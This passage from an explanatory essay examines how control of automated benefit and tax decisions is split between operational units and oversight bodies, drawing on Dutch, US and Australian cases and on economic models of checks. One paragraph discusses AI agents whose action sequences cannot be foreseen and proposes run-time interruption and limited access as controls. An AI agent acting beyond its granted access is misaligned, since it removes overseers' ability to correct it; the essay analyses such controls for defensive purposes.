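# Who should control automated decisions in public agencies: operational units or separate oversight bodies

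## What does it mean to control an automated decision?

Public agencies decide very large numbers of individual cases, such as who gets a benefit, how much tax a household owes and whether a driver pays a fine. Officials once worked through these cases on paper, one at a time. Large agencies now use a case management system, which is software for recording each person's case and for making and carrying out decisions. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports that in the Netherlands in 2014, software settled 77% of child benefit applications without an official. It also settled about 90% of the 11 million tax returns that Dutch citizens file each year.

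An automated decision is one whose outcome is determined by software, whether or not a person gives the final approval. Controlling such a decision means holding a permission, which is the legal or technical power to do one particular thing to the system, such as change a rule or reopen a case. Several groups hold permissions. The operational unit handles the cases and is responsible for speed, volume and cost. The policy owner, often a separate department, is responsible for what the rules should achieve. An IT team or outside vendor writes and maintains the code. An oversight body checks the system and does not answer to the people who run it. Arguments about who should control automated decisions are mostly about how to divide the permissions among these groups.

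### One claim, from form to payment

In an invented example, a shop worker named Joan Pettit applies to a public agency for a monthly housing supplement after her employer cuts her hours. The law grants the supplement to tenants whose income is below a certain limit.

At intake, the applicant fills in an online form and uploads her tenancy agreement and two payslips. Someone chose the form's employment options, "employed" and "unemployed", which leave out people whose hours change from week to week. In the Dutch agencies that Zouridis and colleagues examined, developers had built part of the decision logic into the digital forms, so those with permission to write the rule and those with permission to change the code had already used it before any official opened a file.

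Next comes data matching, in which the system looks Joan up in the population register and requests her income from the tax authority. For Dutch child benefit, shared data is also used to prepare the application itself. When parents register a birth with the municipality, the record goes to the Social Insurance Bank, whose software prepares an application for them to check. Agencies also reuse one another's data even when their definitions match only approximately. In Joan's case, the tax authority supplies last year's wage, from before the cut. The relevant permission at this step is the power to grant access, which means deciding which registers the system may query and which staff may see or correct the data it returns.

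Then the system applies a rule. The statute doesn't define "income", which could mean income over the last month, income over the last twelve months, or a forecast. The policy owner should have decided this when writing the rule. If nobody did, a programmer had to decide it while coding. Joan's agency uses the last twelve months, which puts her over the limit. The agency also runs a statistical model that scores every claim from 0 to 100 on how likely it is to contain an error.

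A score has no effect until someone picks a threshold, the number above which the agency holds a claim and sends it to a caseworker. Suppose 100,000 claims arrive in a year and 1,000 of them contain an error. With the threshold at 80, the agency holds 1,500 claims, of which 600 contain an error and 900 are correct. With the threshold at 60, it holds 6,000, of which 850 contain an error and 5,150 are correct. Lowering the threshold catches 250 more errors but delays 4,250 more correct claims, or seventeen for each extra error caught. Technical expertise cannot settle whether that is a good trade. *How to account for automated decision systems in the public domain?*, an article on the Amsterdam research platform openresearch.amsterdam, treats the choice of acceptable error rates as a value judgment with far-reaching ethical effects.

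Joan scores 71 and the threshold is 60, so her claim goes to a caseworker with a recommendation to refuse it. If she had scored 80, the software would have refused the claim without anyone reviewing it. The caseworker can accept the recommendation. She may also be allowed to override it, which means replacing the system's result in this case with her own decision. In some agencies she can't change the result herself and can only escalate the case, which means sending it to someone else to decide.

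The system then produces a notice and, in an overnight run, pays or refuses everyone in the batch. Whoever holds stop authority can halt that run for all cases. If Joan had already been receiving the supplement, the same outdated wage figure could have caused a wrongful stop, meaning that a payment she was entitled to would be ended or cut. The system does not always send a notice. Dutch child benefit, for example, changes when a child turns 6 or 12, and parents see the underlying decision only if they ask for it.

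If Joan objects, the agency reviews her case. The reviewer needs to read the logs to find out which data and which version of the rule the system used that night, and needs permission to reopen the decision. Miller, the ombudsman who investigates complaints against public bodies in New South Wales, Australia, advises agencies in *A New ‘Machinery of Government’?* to document each version of such a system for this purpose. Reopening a decision can be difficult. In the Dutch systems, staff could not delete a coded decision that the agency had withdrawn. They could only attach a note saying it was inaccurate, and by then other agencies might have acted on the code.

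### The permissions and their usual holders

The table shows a typical arrangement. Agencies differ a good deal, and small ones often give several of these permissions to the same few people.

| Permission | What it lets the holder do | Usual holder | Others with a part in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the rule | Turn the law into precise instructions | Policy owner | IT team or vendor, wherever the instructions leave gaps |
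| Change the code | Alter what the software does | IT team or vendor | Operational manager, who requests changes |
| Set the threshold | Pick the score at which the agency acts | Operational manager | Data analysts in the IT team, who propose the number; policy owner |
| Approve a release | Put a new version into live use | Senior operational manager | IT team, which prepares and tests it; internal assurance, in some agencies |
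| Grant access | Settle who and what may read or change records | Operational manager | IT team, which carries it out |
| Override a case | Replace the system's result for one person | Caseworker, within limits | Operational manager, for larger sums or unusual cases |
| Halt the run | Stop the process for all cases | Operational manager | IT team, which can do it technically; a court, by order |
| Read the logs | See what the system did and why | IT team | Internal assurance; outside overseer, usually on request |
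| Reopen a decision | Decide a closed case again | Caseworker in an objections team | Outside overseer, such as a court or tribunal |

Internal assurance means the agency's own compliance, quality and audit staff. An outside overseer is a court, an ombudsman, a national audit office or a regulator.

Two permissions on the list, approving a release and granting access, affect other people's work. Approving a release is a form of gatekeeping authority, the power to prevent a rule, a release or a single decision from taking effect until one approves it. Granting access is more unusual, because people who can give out permissions can usually give them to themselves. Auditors deal with both through separation of duties, the rule that no one person or unit may carry out every step of a sensitive action. For example, the programmer who writes a change does not also approve its release. The rule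 comes from accounting, where it guards against mistakes and theft. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, includes "segregation of duties" in its *Federal Internal Control Standards* among the control activities for federal agencies to design. The current edition of these standards, which officials call the *Green Book*, took effect with fiscal year 2026.

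### How discretion moved to the designers

In the table, the caseworker holds the override, which looks like the most direct form of control. The override matters less than it used to, and two Dutch scholars of public administration, Bovens and Zouridis (2002), give the standard explanation in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*. They write about discretion, the freedom an official has in applying a rule to a person.

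"From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies" follows the Dutch student grants office over several decades. The office began as a "street-level" bureaucracy, in which officials dealt with applicants directly and had wide discretion. They estimated the income of shopkeeper parents who kept poor accounts. They gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The head of the department once saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education.

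The office began using computers in the mid-1960s, first to store data and print letters. Each automated step forced it to standardise the step before, and by the early 1980s officials who were still formally responsible for assessing applications "merely pressed a button" to accept what the computer proposed. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy. A 1986 law then specified the assessment in detail. Staff typed in the forms, the computer decided, and a person considered the application only if the student objected. Once students began entering their own data, the typists' jobs began to disappear too. The result is a system-level bureaucracy, whose core staff design, maintain and connect systems and never handle an individual case.

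Dutch speeding fines changed in the same way, but faster. Before 1990, a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if the driver showed that a road sign had been missing. After 1990, a camera recorded the number plate, a central collection agency sent a fixed fine, and the law no longer allowed a reduction for a missing sign.

In both cases, discretion moved to the people who turn statutes into decision trees, because they have to define vague terms and choose which databases to connect. For example, the designers built a particular reading of the student finance law's rules on travel expenses into the algorithm, and an administrative court later rejected that reading. The staff who typed in the forms had no say in the outcome and could not have corrected it.

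When Zouridis and colleagues returned to the traffic-fine agency years later, they found a small group of developers in a separate building near the main operation. The developers propose improvements and management approves them. The developers have no formal power to decide anything, but in practice they steer much of the software's development. Economists distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is actual influence over the decision. Real authority tends to go to whoever has the information. A manager who approves a release that only the developers understand has formal authority but not real authority.

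This account rests on a few Dutch agencies, and Bovens and Zouridis confine it to "decision factories" that process thousands of similar cases under detailed law. They do not extend it to teaching or nursing. Later research reviewed by Zouridis and colleagues found that front-line staff keep some latitude in how they enter information, so part of the discretion has stayed with them, hidden from view. Some of the old discretion was also not worth keeping. Bovens and Zouridis cite a study of Dutch expert systems (programs that apply encoded legal rules) in which the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when the software gave full support. Most errors occurred where the support was partial and officials relied on it too heavily, which weakens the case for fixing automation by putting a person at the end of the process.

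### Why a release weighs more than the final click

If Joan's caseworker handles forty files a day, her judgment affects forty people a day. A software release or a change of threshold affects every claimant from the night it takes effect. In the example above, the threshold change held up 4,250 more correct claims without any change to the code.

Both also come earlier, and determine which cases a person will see and what the screen will show her. Dutch officials who handled child benefit by hand saw the claims that the software had flagged as possible fraud, or that had some foreign element for which it lacked data. A claim that the software wrongly treated as routine would never have reached them. Such errors are also hard to find from outside. Miller expects mistakes in translating law into code to remain the most common source of unlawful automated decisions, and points out that they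 may not be obvious to the individuals they affect.

Automated decisions can also be hard to reverse. Dedyaev (2026) argues in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* that a caseworker can soften a harsh rule for one person, but softening an encoded rule requires redesigning the system. His starkest example is MiDAS, a Michigan system for detecting unemployment benefit fraud. A single administrative decision switched it on, but reversing it took nine years and a $20 million settlement. Dedyaev traced six American systems to study a mechanism, so MiDAS shows how much harder it can be to reverse a system than to start one, but not how often this happens.

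The law still tends to focus on the official who makes the final decision. Under Australian law, a statutory power belongs to a person and an agency cannot delegate it to a system, so Miller asks whether the official has enough time, can see the source material and can in practice reject the output. If not, the official is legally responsible for an outcome that other people settled months earlier, when they approved the system's release.

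### Oversight before, during and after the decision

A person who wants to check an automated decision can do so at three moments, and each calls for different permissions.

Approving decisions before they take effect requires the power to block them. Dutch municipal welfare offices used to send every caseworker decision to a legal colleague before it took effect. Bovens and Zouridis proposed something similar for software. When a new law comes in, a review should set out in advance how the agency will automate it and which policy choices the automation involves. A check at this stage can prevent harm altogether, but the reviewer has to foresee how the rule will work on real data.

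Whoever monitors a system during operation needs its logs and either the authority to stop it or a quick way to reach someone who has that authority. In *The Spectrum of AI Integration*, Martin, Surani and colleagues (2024) recommend that agencies regularly have people check a random sample of the system's outputs for correctness and fairness, which they call a "human alongside the loop". Random sampling picks up errors that nobody has complained about, and the checking keeps staff in practice at doing the work themselves.

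Objections, court appeals and audits review a decision after it is made, which requires the logs and permission to reopen the decision. The Netherlands makes an objection procedure compulsory, so a person would at least read Joan's objection there. But people object only if they notice something is wrong, and the parents whose child benefit changes without a letter may not notice. A successful objection also tends to correct only that one case. The rule that produced the error stays in place until someone with permission to change it hears about the problem and acts.

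### Three lines inside the agency

Organisations usually sort their internal checks by who carries them out. The most common scheme, from a professional body called the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), has three lines. The first line delivers the service and manages its risks. In Joan's agency, these are the caseworkers and operational managers. The second line is made up of specialists in areas such as legal compliance, information security and quality, who advise, monitor and challenge the first line. The third line is internal audit, which is independent of management and reports to the organisation's governing body. Courts, ombudsmen and outside auditors are outside all three lines.

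The IIA says the second line is "never fully independent from management", whatever its reporting lines, though people sometimes take it for an independent check. It also says an organisation may blend first- and second-line roles, even in one person. A compliance team that signs off releases may be very useful, but it is not an oversight body if it answers to the head of operations.

Internal auditors face a different difficulty, because they protect their independence by taking no management decisions and by declining to give assurance on anything for which they are, or recently were, responsible. If Joan's agency asked its auditors to approve each release, they could no longer give an independent opinion on it. Under the model, gatekeeping therefore tends to fall to the second line, which is less independent, while the third line only observes. The IIA replaced its earlier paper on 8 July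 2026, according to its *Statements of Position*, and the new text still calls for safeguards when the head of audit takes on second-line work. The revision kept the division into three lines, according to an accounting firm's summary, *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026).

### Rules, learned models and agents

What needs controlling depends partly on the tool's role in the decision process. Martin and colleagues place the possible uses of AI in an unemployment claim on a spectrum from text recognition, through flagging suspicious claims and drafting a preliminary decision, to full adjudication. They want scrutiny to rise with the tool's autonomy, so software that makes a claimant's payslip legible should need fewer safeguards than software that refuses the claim.

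What control means also depends on how the tool works. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, distinguish five types. The simplest is the hand-coded system, in which people write the rules. The benefit eligibility platforms of Florida, Texas and California are of this type, and their failures typically came from wrongly coded rules. A reviewer can in principle read and correct such rules before release, but thousands of them may interact, and in the old Dutch systems even IT experts could not separate the decision rules from the surrounding software. Reading the rules may also not be enough to spot their effects. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a rule that refuses anyone who has been out of work for more than six months, which looks neutral but may exclude women who took maternity leave.

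In a learned model, an algorithm derives the rule from past cases instead of a person writing it. People control the decision by choosing those cases, the variables the model may use, the threshold, and when to retrain the model (which amounts to a new release). Some of these models are "glass boxes". Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, for example, scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect with a logistic regression, a formula that gives each fact about the family a fixed weight, which auditors can inspect. Other models are "black boxes" whose logic even experts cannot follow, so auditors have to feed them test cases and compare the results. A policy owner who is used to approving the wording of rules has none to approve here, and the threshold may be the only setting she can both understand and change.

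Rystrøm and colleagues class large language models, the technology behind chatbots, as general-purpose systems. An outside company trains the model for many uses, and the agency adapts it without controlling the training or, often, knowing what data went into it. The agency can still test the model on its own tasks before release. New York City did too little testing of its MyCity chatbot, which wrongly told businesses that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips.

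Agents are language models with access to tools that take a series of actions towards a goal. Estonia is rebuilding its government chatbot, Bürokratt, along these lines, so that it can query state databases on a citizen's behalf. An agent on Joan's claim might write to her employer for a new payslip, correct the income record and schedule the payment, in an order no programmer specified. Whoever approves the release can examine the agent's instructions and tools, but not the steps it will take next month. Rystrøm and colleagues conclude that agencies need to watch and interrupt agents while they run, because evaluation afterwards comes too late. Permissions to halt the run and to grant access, which look like routine administration in an older system, therefore matter more. For example, an agent that can read payment records but not change them cannot stop anyone's payment by itself.

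## Why divide control, and when does a second gate reduce errors?

When a permission moves out of the operational unit, another team has to learn the work, and cases wait while it does its part. Lawyers justify this extra work and delay by the risk that people will judge their own work too kindly. Economists point to what happens to effort and evidence when one unit has several aims at once. These are reasons for someone outside operations to hold certain permissions, but they don't establish whether a second approval will reduce mistakes. That depends on how the two checkers' errors combine and on whether each checker still works as hard as before.

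### Nobody should judge their own case

Under an old common-law maxim, nobody may be a judge in their own cause. A judge who owns shares in a company, for example, shouldn't hear its lawsuit. The same worry applies to officials with no money at stake, because someone who has spent months building a case against a person would have to admit a mistake to decide in that person's favour.

American regulators often bring cases and also decide them. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, issues a complaint against a company and later decides whether the allegations are true. Under section 554(d) of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 statute on how federal agencies make rules and decisions, an employee who investigates or prosecutes a case may not take part in or advise on the decision in that case or a factually related one. The official who hears the evidence may not work under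 the investigators' supervision, and may not consult anyone about a disputed fact unless all parties have notice and a chance to take part. A federal appeals court explained in *Grolier Incorporated v. Federal Trade Commission* that the APA requires this internal separation to reduce the unfairness of putting both jobs in one agency.

The law journal article *Separation of Functions* (1984) notes that the separation restricts only staff below the agency heads, so commissioners may approve a complaint and then rule on it. Some agencies' own rules cover future roles as well as past ones. The US Department of Energy's rule on nuclear safety penalties, published as *Separation of functions* in the online federal code (eCFR), excludes anyone who "has been, is or will be" responsible for investigating or prosecuting the matter.

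The US Constitution requires less than the APA does. Quimbee's *Withrow v. Larkin* summarises a case in which a state medical board of practising doctors investigated a Dr Larkin, then told him it would hold a hearing on whether to suspend his licence. A district court blocked the hearing because the same board would be prosecutor and judge. In 1975 the US Supreme Court reversed, holding that combining investigation and adjudication does not, "without more", create an unconstitutional risk of bias. Anyone who objects must also show something further, such as a decision-maker's personal stake or closed mind.

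Redish and McCall (2018), in *Due Process Free Expression and the Administrative State*, call the ruling "embarrassingly poorly reasoned" and argue that the same arrangement in a court would plainly violate due process. Vollmer, in *Accusers as Adjudicators in Agency Enforcement Proceedings*, accepts that *Withrow* has been the settled view for decades, but thinks *Williams v. Pennsylvania*, a 2016 case about disqualifying judges, raises a substantial question about part of it.

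The doctrine applies only partly to software. It separates investigators from decision-makers case by case, and section 554(d) covers only formal hearings on the record, which most benefit claims never reach. A team that sets a fraud threshold has not investigated any individual, so the section does not cover it, yet the team has taken a position on thousands of people at once. If the same team decides whether the threshold is causing wrongful stops, it is judging its own work with its reputation at stake.

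### Measured work crowds out unmeasured work

Even a fair-minded team may neglect the parts of its job that nobody can measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. The worker spends time on a task until the extra reward from another hour no longer makes up for the strain. In the model, an hour is equally tiring on any task, so a higher reward for one task draws attention away from the others.

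Holmstrom and Milgrom's leading example is a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill tested skills instead of encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the opponents can be right, and that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when some of the work can be measured well. The harder a task is to measure, the weaker the reward should be for any task that competes with it for attention.

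This problem is acute in a benefits agency. A manager can count the claims closed this week and the cost of each, but wrongful stops take months to count because they are discovered mostly through objections. Few agencies pay caseworkers by the file, but Tirole (1993), in *The Internal Organization of Government*, explains why the problem persists without bonuses. Officials care about promotion and reputation, so they build their careers around a mission that others can see them fulfil. That mission may not be the one that serves the public best, and officials may not benefit from pursuing one that balances several goals.

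Holmstrom and Milgrom also model how to divide tasks between two workers. A worker whose pay depends on an imperfect measure bears a risk, since bad luck can look like bad work. The cost of that risk is ½rα²σ², where r is the worker's dislike of risk, α is the reward per unit of measured performance, and σ² is the variance of the measure's random error. If two workers share responsibility for a task, the employer bears this cost twice, so the model assigns each task to one person. It also groups easily measured tasks into one job and hard-to-measure tasks into another. Strong targets then do little damage in the measurable job, because the worker has no unmeasured duties to neglect.

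One economic argument for a separate checker is that operations can keep its targets for speed and cost while someone without those targets answers for correctness. There is also an economic reason to remove permissions, because Holmstrom and Milgrom treat restrictions on what a worker may do as a substitute for rewards when performance is hard to measure. Barring an operational manager from changing a threshold alone would be one such restriction.

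They add that quality and output are not always separable, because the same twenty minutes of a caseworker's time determine both how quickly and how accurately a case is handled. A separate checker may catch some of the mistakes, but the caseworker is still under pressure to hurry.

### Giving two people opposite aims

Another economic argument for dividing control is that a single official who is rewarded for the outcome has little reason to look for evidence on both sides. Tirole uses this argument to explain why governments give ministries conflicting missions when they could tell every ministry to serve the public interest.

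Suppose Joan Pettit, the tenant in the earlier example, now receives the housing supplement and the agency reviews it. There may be evidence that her income has risen, which would reduce the payment, and evidence that her rent has risen, which would increase it. If the caseworker finds both, the two changes cancel out and the payment stays the same. The agency gives a caseworker 100 points of credit when a review changes the payment and nothing when it doesn't. Each search has a 60% chance of finding something and takes effort equivalent to 5 points.

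A caseworker who searches on one side expects 0.6 × 100 − 5 = 55 points. If she searches on both, the payment changes only when exactly one search succeeds, which happens 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time, so she expects 48 − 10 = 38 points. She therefore stops after one search, and the agency never learns about the other side of the case. Tirole shows that when each search has a more than 50% chance of success, no set of rewards for the three outcomes will make one person search on both sides.

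Two officers will look for evidence on both sides if one earns credit only when the payment goes down and the other only when it goes up. Each earns the credit when she finds evidence for her side and her colleague finds none. This happens 24% of the time, so a credit of about 21 points is enough to justify the effort.

Dewatripont and Tirole published a full version of this theory in 1999. Beniers, Dur and Swank extend it in *Sequential Advocacy* (2003) and compare it to a trial, where neither the prosecutor nor the defence lawyer has the primary task of finding the truth. They also consider having the advocates take turns, as in many European budgets, where the spending ministry argues for money first and the finance ministry looks for cuts afterwards. Taking turns lets the agency set the second advocate's reward in the light of what the first one found, which makes the search cheaper to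 motivate, but the decision is slower or based on less information. The sequence is the same when operations proposes a stop and an overseer then looks for reasons against it.

Advocates also hide evidence. An officer who earns credit only for reductions has no reason to mention the higher rent if she finds it. Tirole expects such a system to keep the status quo too often, because one side may conceal evidence against its own cause while the other side finds nothing. The argument for advocates also weakens if managers can judge the file itself. They could then reward one official directly for each piece of evidence, and that official would search for evidence on both sides. An agency that audits the quality of its files therefore has less need for opposing advocates.

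The claimant can be one of the advocates. Iossa and Palumbo, in *Information Provision and Monitoring of the Decision-Maker*, model disputes in which the losing party can appeal. They find that appeals restrain a self-serving decision-maker better when the parties supply the evidence than when an independent investigator does. This is a reason to show Joan the wage figure before the agency acts on it, though showing her the figure helps less if she doesn't understand the notice or has no payslip to send.

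Tirole also describes a division of control that takes effect only when something goes wrong. A spending ministry supervises a public enterprise while its project stays on budget, and the finance ministry takes over if costs run too high. The threat of a takeover makes the enterprise more careful at the start, because the spending ministry on its own would probably finish the project once the early money was gone. By analogy, an operational unit could hold stop authority until the share of overturned decisions passes a fixed limit, when an overseer would take it over.

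### How two gates change the errors

None of this shows that two approvals are better than one. Sah and Stiglitz work out the basic mathematics in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1985, published in a journal in 1986), using two screeners who accept or reject projects and sometimes make mistakes. Let p be the probability that one screener accepts a particular project, and assume the two judge independently.

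If two screeners each independently accept a project with probability p, the project goes ahead with probability p² when both must accept, and 1 − (1 − p)², or 2p − p², when one acceptance is enough. The second probability is higher by 2p(1 − p), which is positive whenever p is between 0 and 1. A good project with a 90% chance of acceptance by each screener has an 81% chance of going ahead when both must accept and a 99% chance when only one must. For a bad project with a 30% chance of acceptance by each screener, the figures are 9% and 51%. Requiring both approvals therefore stops more bad projects but also more good ones, however the agency is organised.

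Which arrangement is better depends on what comes in and what each error costs. Suppose a share s of the projects is good, each good one is worth g, each bad one loses b, and their chances of passing one screener are p₁ and p₂. Letting either screener accept is better when

s · g · p₁(1 − p₁) > (1 − s) · b · p₂(1 − p₂).

A higher share of good projects, or a larger gain from each, favours "either". A costlier mistake favours "both".

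Political scientists approached the same problem through reliability. In 1969 Martin Landau defended duplication in government against the charge that it was wasteful. If two independent units each fail one time in ten, both will fail together only one time in a hundred. In *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, Heimann (1993) extended Landau's work into a wider theory of organisational reliability and applied it to NASA. He distinguished acting when one shouldn't from failing to act when one should. Units in parallel, any of which can act, guard against inaction, while units in series, all of which must agree, guard against wrong action. A proposal to add checks is therefore incomplete without a description of how they connect.

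### A worked example

In a hypothetical agency, software proposes 10,000 stops in a year, of which 1,000 are wrong. The operational unit blocks 80% of the wrong stops and 5% of the right ones. A separate overseer, who knows the cases less well, blocks 60% of the wrong stops and 10% of the right ones.

Operations alone lets through 200 wrong stops and blocks 450 right ones. If both reviewers must approve, a wrong stop gets through with probability 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, so 80 get through. A right stop passes both reviews with probability 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, so the reviewers block 1,305 of the 9,000 right stops. If approval from either reviewer is enough, a stop fails only when both block it, so 520 wrong stops get through and 45 right ones fail.

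| Arrangement | Wrong stops that take effect | Right stops blocked | Files the overseer reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations alone | 200 | 450 | 0 |
| Both must approve | 80 | 1,305 | 8,750 |
| Either may approve | 520 | 45 | 1,250 |
| Both must approve, but the overseer catches only 10% of the wrong stops that operations missed | 180 | 1,305 | 8,750 |

Files go to operations first, and the overseer reads only those whose outcome is still undecided. The bottom row assumes that the overseer still blocks 10% of correct stops.

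Compared with operations alone, requiring both approvals prevents 120 wrong stops and blocks 855 more right ones, or about seven for each wrong stop prevented. Each blocked right stop means the agency keeps paying someone who is no longer entitled until it next reviews the case. Leaving staff costs aside, the extra gate is worth having if a wrong stop does more than about seven times the harm of one such overpayment. The harm is probably that large when a tenant loses her home, but probably not when a payment is a few dollars short and the agency can correct it next month.

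The overseer in this example is worse than operations at both tasks but still removes more than half of the remaining wrong stops. A weak checker can therefore be useful, but the agency should compare it with making operations stricter. If operations alone could get down to 80 wrong stops while blocking fewer than 1,305 right ones, the stricter single gate would do better and require 8,750 fewer readings. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, include the cost of evaluation in their analysis for this reason, along with committees that can require different levels of agreement.

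A committee can do better than either simple rule. *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures*, a later note on Sah and Stiglitz, argues that pure hierarchies and polyarchies are usually inefficient. Suppose the agency in the example sends every disagreement to a senior reviewer who is as accurate as operations and whose errors are independent of the others'. A majority of the three then decides each case, and the agency makes 168 wrong stops and blocks 108 right ones. Both figures are lower than when operations decides alone. However, the overseer has to read all 10,000 files, and the senior reviewer has to read 1,700 of them.

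### Whether the second checker sees anything new

Everything above except the bottom row of the table assumes that errors are independent, which agencies have little reason to expect. If the register holds last year's wage for Joan, the caseworker and an overseer who opens the same file will both read the wrong figure, so they can agree and both be wrong.

In the bottom row, the overseer catches 20 of the 200 wrong stops that operations missed, so 180 people still wrongly lose their payments. The second gate now blocks about 43 correct stops for each wrong one it prevents, up from seven. A wrong stop would have to be about 43 times as harmful as an overpayment to justify the second gate.

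An ordinary audit might not reveal the problem. Suppose the overseer would still catch 600 of the 1,000 wrong stops: 580 of the 800 that operations blocks anyway, and 20 of the 200 that it passes. An auditor who tested her on a random sample of the software's proposals would find the same 60% catch rate as in the independent case, although she would prevent only 20 wrong stops instead of 120. The useful figure is her catch rate among cases that operations has approved.

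An agency should therefore choose a second checker at least as much for her different information as for her accuracy. An overseer who phones the claimant, asks for a recent payslip or compares the decision with the statute can catch errors that the case file doesn't show. If she caught 90% of what operations missed, only 20 wrong stops would get through, far fewer than if her errors were independent of those operations made. The advocates model supports the same conclusion, since a checker who looks for reasons against a stop is more likely to look at different evidence.

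### Which act the gate controls

A gate keeps the current situation in place until the review ends. Joan keeps her income while a decision to stop her payments is reviewed, but if the gate is on releasing her first payment, she has no income during the review.

Suppose the 10,000 proposals are new payments, of which 9,000 are correct and 1,000 are not, and the reviewers are as accurate as before. If both must approve, the agency makes only 80 wrong payments but delays 1,305 correct ones. If either may approve, it delays 45 correct payments and makes 520 wrong ones. An agency that mainly wants to protect claimants would therefore require two approvals to stop a payment and one to start it. An agency worried about fraud might do the reverse, and should be open about who bears the delay.

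The authority to stop an automated process also needs to be assigned carefully. Letting either operations or the overseer halt a batch of benefit terminations protects the people in it, but if either can halt the monthly payment run, the more cautious of the two can hold up every claimant's payment. A gate on software releases can also help or harm, because a gate that delays a harmful rule will also delay the correction of one.

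Gating a release takes much less work than gating thousands of stops, since the reviewer examines one change and can spend weeks on it. But the averages in the table are no longer useful, because a faulty rule that both reviewers miss affects every case it covers, so an agency may still want to sample individual cases after a release.

### Do checkers relax when someone else is checking?

The arithmetic also depends on accuracy staying fixed. Sah and Stiglitz recognise that an organisation's structure affects both the errors people make and how those errors combine, and Landau's critics build on this point. A caseworker who knows that an overseer will read the file may read it less carefully, and the overseer may assume that operations has done the hard part.

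In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that adding safeguards can make a system less safe. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts had urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear facilities. Sagan gave three reasons why this could make the facilities less secure. One of the new guards might be working with the attackers, and that single fault could defeat the whole force (engineers call this a common-mode error). Guards might leave the work to each other (social shirking). Managers who felt safer might take more risks (overcompensation). In a benefits agency, for example, managers might lower a fraud threshold because they expect oversight to catch the mistakes.

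Bunn (2004) sets out Sagan's shirking model in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a reply in the same journal issue. In the model, one guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards are therefore 60% effective each and 84% effective together. Combined effectiveness falls to about 56% with five guards and to zero with six.

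Bunn accepts that guards affect one another, but he shows that the collapse depends heavily on assuming that each added guard subtracts a fixed amount from everyone's effectiveness. If each one instead multiplies it by 0.85, the total rises above 90% and never collapses, and with 0.95 it approaches 100%. He finds the multiplicative version more plausible because many facilities around the world employ large guard forces. A larger force can also improve individual performance. Guards at some American plants said they would probably run from an attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned, and they might stay if there were more of them. A larger force also makes a two-person rule possible, so that nobody is alone with a critical task.

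Later modelling supports part of Sagan's argument. *Redundancy and Reliability* shows with a formal model that free-riding can make a system with more redundancy less reliable, though the loss stays small if relaxing slightly greatly eases each person's burden. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a security system and found support for two of the three mechanisms. Common-mode error made the system backfire, and shirking wasted effort and made the common-mode problem worse. Overcompensation did not cause a backfire. Both results come from models, and Bunn's complaint that nobody has public data on the strength of the effects applies to them too.

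In the benefits example, how far reviewers can relax before the second gate stops reducing errors depends on how independent the gates are. With an independent overseer who catches 60% of wrong stops, operations' catch rate would have to fall from 80% to 50% before two gates let through as many wrong stops as one. With an overseer who catches only 10% of what operations misses, a fall to just under 78% is enough. If both reviewers relax by Sagan's 15 points, to 65% and 45%, then even with independent errors about 193 wrong stops take effect in a year, compared with 200 under operations alone.

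The multitask model's rule that each task should have one owner is probably the best reply to Sagan. Shirking is most tempting when two people do the same check and share the blame. It is less tempting if operations is accountable for the facts, the overseer is accountable for whether those facts legally justify a stop, and the agency records each one's errors separately. This division also makes their errors less alike, though the two may still rely on the same register.

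Bunn wanted to settle the question with tests in which mock attackers try to break into a facility. He noted that guards know when a test is under way, which hides ordinary shirking. He also said that people outside the guard force should design the tests. A benefits agency could run a better test for less money. It could plant fictitious cases with known errors among those that operations has already approved, tell neither team which they are, and count how many the overseer catches. It could also plant similar cases at the start of the process, before and after the second gate is added, to find out whether operations has become less careful.

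## What happens when the unit that runs the system also controls the checks?

A second reviewer can stop errors only if they see the evidence and have the power to act on it. In Australia's Robodebt scheme (2015 to 2019), the department that ran the system also controlled much of what its overseers learned about it. In Michigan's unemployment insurance system, MiDAS (2013 to 2015), the agency accused people of fraud based on software findings that nobody had reviewed.

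### How Robodebt turned annual wages into debts

In Australia, the Department of Human Services (the operating department) paid benefits and recovered overpayments, while the Department of Social Services (the policy department) administered the law. Robodebt began in 2014 in the operating department's compliance branch, which was under growing pressure to review more cases. This account comes from the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), which condenses the findings of the public inquiry into the scheme.

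A person's benefit depended on their income each fortnight, but the tax office held only the annual totals that employers reported. Before Robodebt, a mismatch between those totals and a person's own reports was a reason to investigate. A compliance officer examined the file and spoke to the recipient, and could require information from the employer. Officers had reviewed about 20,000 such files for each year of data, according to the inquiry's report, as excerpted in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*.

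Under Robodebt, the department asked recipients to explain online any mismatch between their reported income and the tax office figure. If a recipient didn't reply or couldn't disprove the tax office figure, the system spread that annual wage evenly over the fortnights and treated any excess over the reported income as undeclared.

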